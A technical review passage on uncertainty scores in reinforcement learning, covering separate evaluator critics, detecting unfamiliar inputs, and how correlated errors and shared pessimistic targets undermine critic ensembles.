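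One response is to compute the score from a separate network that predicts something other than value. *Query The Agent* (2022) measures uncertainty by the disagreement among networks that predict the next state. This design outperformed bootstrapped Q-networks and deep ensembles. But all the versions scored uncertainty by next-state predictions, so the comparison does not show whether these are a better basis for a score than Q-values. Predicting states also requires additional networks, and some prediction errors have no effect on reward. An agent that penalised all errors would avoid places where, say, the background is hard to predict.

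Another approach is to have a separate critic value the chosen action. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses two critics to rank candidate actions for the next state and an evaluator critic to value the selected one. It caps the evaluator's estimate at the average of the first two critics' estimates, then uses the result to adjust the training target. When the full method was added to three standard algorithms on four simulated robot tasks, it had the highest average return in all twelve combinations.

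A separate evaluator reduces the inflation caused by selection only to the extent that its errors are independent of the selector's. If the two sets of errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, selection inflates the evaluator's value by ρ times as much as the selector's. For ten equally good actions with unit noise, the selector's inflation is 1.54, and with a correlation of 0.8 the evaluator's would still be 1.23 before any cap. Separate parameters reduce the correlation, but critics that learn from the same experience will share some errors.

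### Scores on unfamiliar inputs

The inputs that most call for a warning are often ones the scorer was not trained on. Charpentier and colleagues tested how well several methods detect such inputs by replacing the states of their control tasks with random noise. Uncertainty estimates from ensembles and dropout distinguished the noise from normal states poorly, while those from the evidential network and deep kernel learning did so very well. The latter two methods measure how far an input is from the training data, so their uncertainty should rise with that distance.

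Random noise is an easy test, since it looks nothing like a real state. Disturbances to the agent's actions were the hardest changes to detect, and none of the four methods has a theoretical guarantee for them. The deep kernel method failed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used a harder test for learned models of the environment. They trained policies inside a model without any penalty, kept the five whose predicted returns were most inflated, and replayed their actions in the real simulator to measure the model's errors. For a running robot, the rank correlation between an ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.82 on data collected by other policies, but only 0.61 where the policies exploited the model. For a hopping robot it was 0.79 in both tests,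 so exploitation does not always make the scores worse.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes prediction error on out-of-distribution inputs as typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. Lu and colleagues' figures support this for their best scores, but two of the six scores they compared had correlations close to zero for the running robot. Even a high rank correlation would not show that the scores match the size of the errors.

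Scores based on distance from the data are a reasonable safeguard, but they can make an agent too cautious. Lu and colleagues found that successful penalties can be low far from the data, because a model may predict accurately there. A distance-based score would mark those regions as unreliable and could keep the agent from good actions. Testing scores on the inputs the policy steers the agent toward would be more informative, but it requires a simulator or real trials, which may not be available in offline learning.

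### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble's spread measures only the part of the error that differs between its members. Suppose each of k critics has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

typical spread = σ√(1 − ρ)

typical error of the average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ten critics, σ = 10 and ρ = 0.9, the spread is about 3.2, but the average is typically wrong by 9.54. Using a hundred critics would reduce that error only to 9.49. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) notes that averaging is pointless in the extreme case where errors are perfectly correlated. The spread would then be zero.

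Critics can become this similar very early. In *DNS* (2022), ten critics trained on the same targets started with distinct Q-values. After about fifteen training steps, far too few to learn accurate values, their Q-values were almost identical in nearly every run in all three test environments.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that shared targets can turn a penalty into a bonus. Suppose the critics generalise so that lowering the target for state Y by 1 raises the value of state X by 0.9. The critics disagree by 0.5 at X and by 2 at Y. With shared pessimistic targets, the penalty of 2 at Y raises X by 1.8, which outweighs X's own penalty of 0.5 and leaves X 1.3 too high. In 221 of 1,000 simulated examples with linear critics, at least one value received such a bonus.

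To fix this, they let each critic bootstrap from its own values and apply the penalty only when improving the policy. The disagreement at Y then adds to the disagreement at X. If the two disagreements are independent, the spread at X is √(0.5² + 1.8²), or about 1.9, and it always counts as a penalty.

This made a large difference in the AntMaze tasks. On the two largest mazes, 64 independent critics scored about 72, compared with 40 and 48 for IQL, while versions with shared pessimistic targets failed completely. SAC-N and EDAC also train their critics on a shared minimum, which may help explain why both scored zero in Tarasov and colleagues' maze tests.

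Training independent critics is slow. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that four networks trained at 64 per cent of the speed of a single critic, and 64 networks at 11 per cent. Networks that shared all but their last layer ran at 88 per cent of the single critic's speed with 64 outputs, but they were unreliable in the mazes. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) describes an option that takes less computation, in which each critic draws its own random batches from the shared memory of past experience. This makes the errors less correlated, but it can't correct errors caused by experience missing from that memory.

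When the members of an ensemble take turns collecting data, each learns mostly from data the others collected. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) studies the resulting performance gap between individual members and agents trained alone. Sharing layers between members makes the data more suitable for each one, but reduces the diversity that the uncertainty estimate depends on.

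Zou and colleagues add a minimum uncertainty, so that a value is never treated as certain even when two critics agree on it. They set the minimum to 0.05 and checked it on separate data with artificial noise, including noise common to both critics. In a real task, however, nobody knows how large the common error is. The minimum is also the same for every action, so it cannot show which values are wrong when the critics agree.
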